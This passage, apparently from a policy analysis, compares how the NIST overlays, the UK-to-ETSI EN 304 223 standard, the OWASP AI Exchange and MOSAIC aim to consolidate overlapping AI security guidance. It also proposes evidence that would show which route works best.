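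Adding to existing frameworks doesn't prevent new documents either. NIST (2026) planned to put the content of the outline into two new reports, numbered 8605 and 8605A. The overlays also draw on the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, which already has a draft successor. Unless NIST updates that reference, the first overlay may cite an old edition when it comes out.

This approach suits organizations that already use NIST's frameworks. A German manufacturer with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would benefit less, because it would first need a crosswalk between ISO's controls and NIST's. Some AI attacks also fit poorly under outcomes written for ordinary systems. For example, SAFE-AI has a single control for model poisoning.

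### From a UK code to a European standard

The UK government took a more conventional route. It published a draft code of practice for the cyber security of AI in May 2024 and the final version in January 2025. The code builds on the joint guidelines whose development NCSC led in 2023. The government then submitted the code to ETSI, which issued it as a technical specification in April 2025 and announced the full European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026.

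The ETSI standard has 13 principles that cover a system's life from design to disposal. It assigns requirements to particular roles, such as the developer and the organization that operates the system, as some commenters wanted NIST's profile to do. ETSI publishes the standard for free, so a small supplier can read the requirements that a customer has included in a contract.

Unlike the other routes, a European standard leads to some consolidation, because national standards bodies in Europe must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. But this rule applies only to formal national standards, so OWASP's lists, ATLAS, NIST's publications and ISO/IEC 27090 all remain, and most of the overlap is among those.

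EN 304 223 also doesn't replace the security standard that CEN and CENELEC are preparing to support the EU's AI Act. A company that sells a high-risk system in Europe could end up following EN 304 223 for its customers and the other standard for the law. ETSI has shown that a government's code can become a standard in under two years when most of the text already exists. It is harder to say how often buyers ask for EN 304 223, because there appears to be no public count of contracts that require it.

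### Feeding text into formal standards

The OWASP AI Exchange writes text that standards committees can adopt. According to its charter, OWASP wants the Exchange's overview of threats and controls to align with and feed into formal standards, through open collaboration and liaisons with working groups. If a committee uses the text, the standard and the free guide match from the start, so nobody has to map one to the other afterward.

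The Exchange very likely contributed material to ISO/IEC 27090, and OWASP says it also shaped the draft security standard for the AI Act. On that evidence, it has influenced formal standards more than MOSAIC has. But a standards committee can change the material it receives, so a developer who relies on the Exchange because it is free can't assume that it matches the paid standard an auditor uses.

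Much of this depends on one person. According to the SANS Institute, Van der Veer founded the Exchange, led the session at which MOSAIC formed, and co-edits the AI Act security standard. This is efficient because the same expert can notice when two texts diverge, but a mistaken view of a threat could also reach several documents and look like agreement among them.

| Route | What it changes | Delivered by early December 2026 | Who decides the text | Main weakness |
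|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | Terms and plans of separate publishers | A roadmap, a repository and a test version of a shared taxonomy | Each member | Members can agree on terms and leave their documents as they are |
| NIST's profile and overlays | AI advice inside existing frameworks | A preliminary draft of the profile; a concept paper and one outline for the overlays | NIST | Slow, and most useful to organizations that already follow NIST |
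| UK code to ETSI | A government code becomes a formal standard | A finished standard, EN 304 223 | ETSI and national standards bodies | Leaves most overlapping documents in place |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Source text for standards committees | Contributions to ISO/IEC 27090 and to the draft AI Act standard | The committees | Readers can't trace what a committee adopted |

### Facts that would favor each route

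The choice depends partly on how often the documents contradict each other. Researchers could take 100 instructions on one subject, such as logging what agents do, from five documents and ask security staff whether one company could follow them all. If many pairs were incompatible, that would be a good reason to give one document authority over the rest. If staff could follow nearly all of them, common terms would be enough, and MOSAIC's lighter approach would make more sense.

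MOSAIC also has to change what its members publish. A fair test will be whether the next editions of OWASP's lists and the Cloud Security Alliance's catalog use the same definitions. A better test would give the same 50 incidents to analysts who use different members' documents, before and after the members adopt common terms. The definitions will have helped only if the analysts' counts get closer.

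The case for NIST's approach depends on how much of AI security is ordinary security. If the finished overlays add only a few sentences to most controls, an organization that already follows SP 800-53 will gain little from separate AI frameworks. If NIST has to rewrite most of the controls, or keeps finding attacks that no existing control suits, the SP 800-53 structure is probably wrong for AI. Timing also matters because companies that deploy agents now will choose another guide while they wait for an overlay.

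A formal standard such as EN 304 223 would be most valuable if customers accepted one assessment against it in place of their own questionnaires. An AI developer could count how many of its customers did so in a year. If they still sent questionnaires, the developer would have to report the same test against the standard as well.

The case for the AI Exchange's route would be stronger if committees published which contributions they used. Readers could then check whether the contributed text shortened the drafting and whether the final standard still agreed with the free version.

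Evidence on how soon each source covers new attacks would help decide how much variety to keep. Someone could take the attack types that became common in the past three years and record when each first appeared in ATLAS, an OWASP list, NIST's taxonomy and a formal standard. If the quick lists were usually a year or more ahead of the other sources, withdrawing them would leave defenders without advice when they most needed it. If the lists mostly repeated one another within a few months, publishers could drop several of them with little loss.
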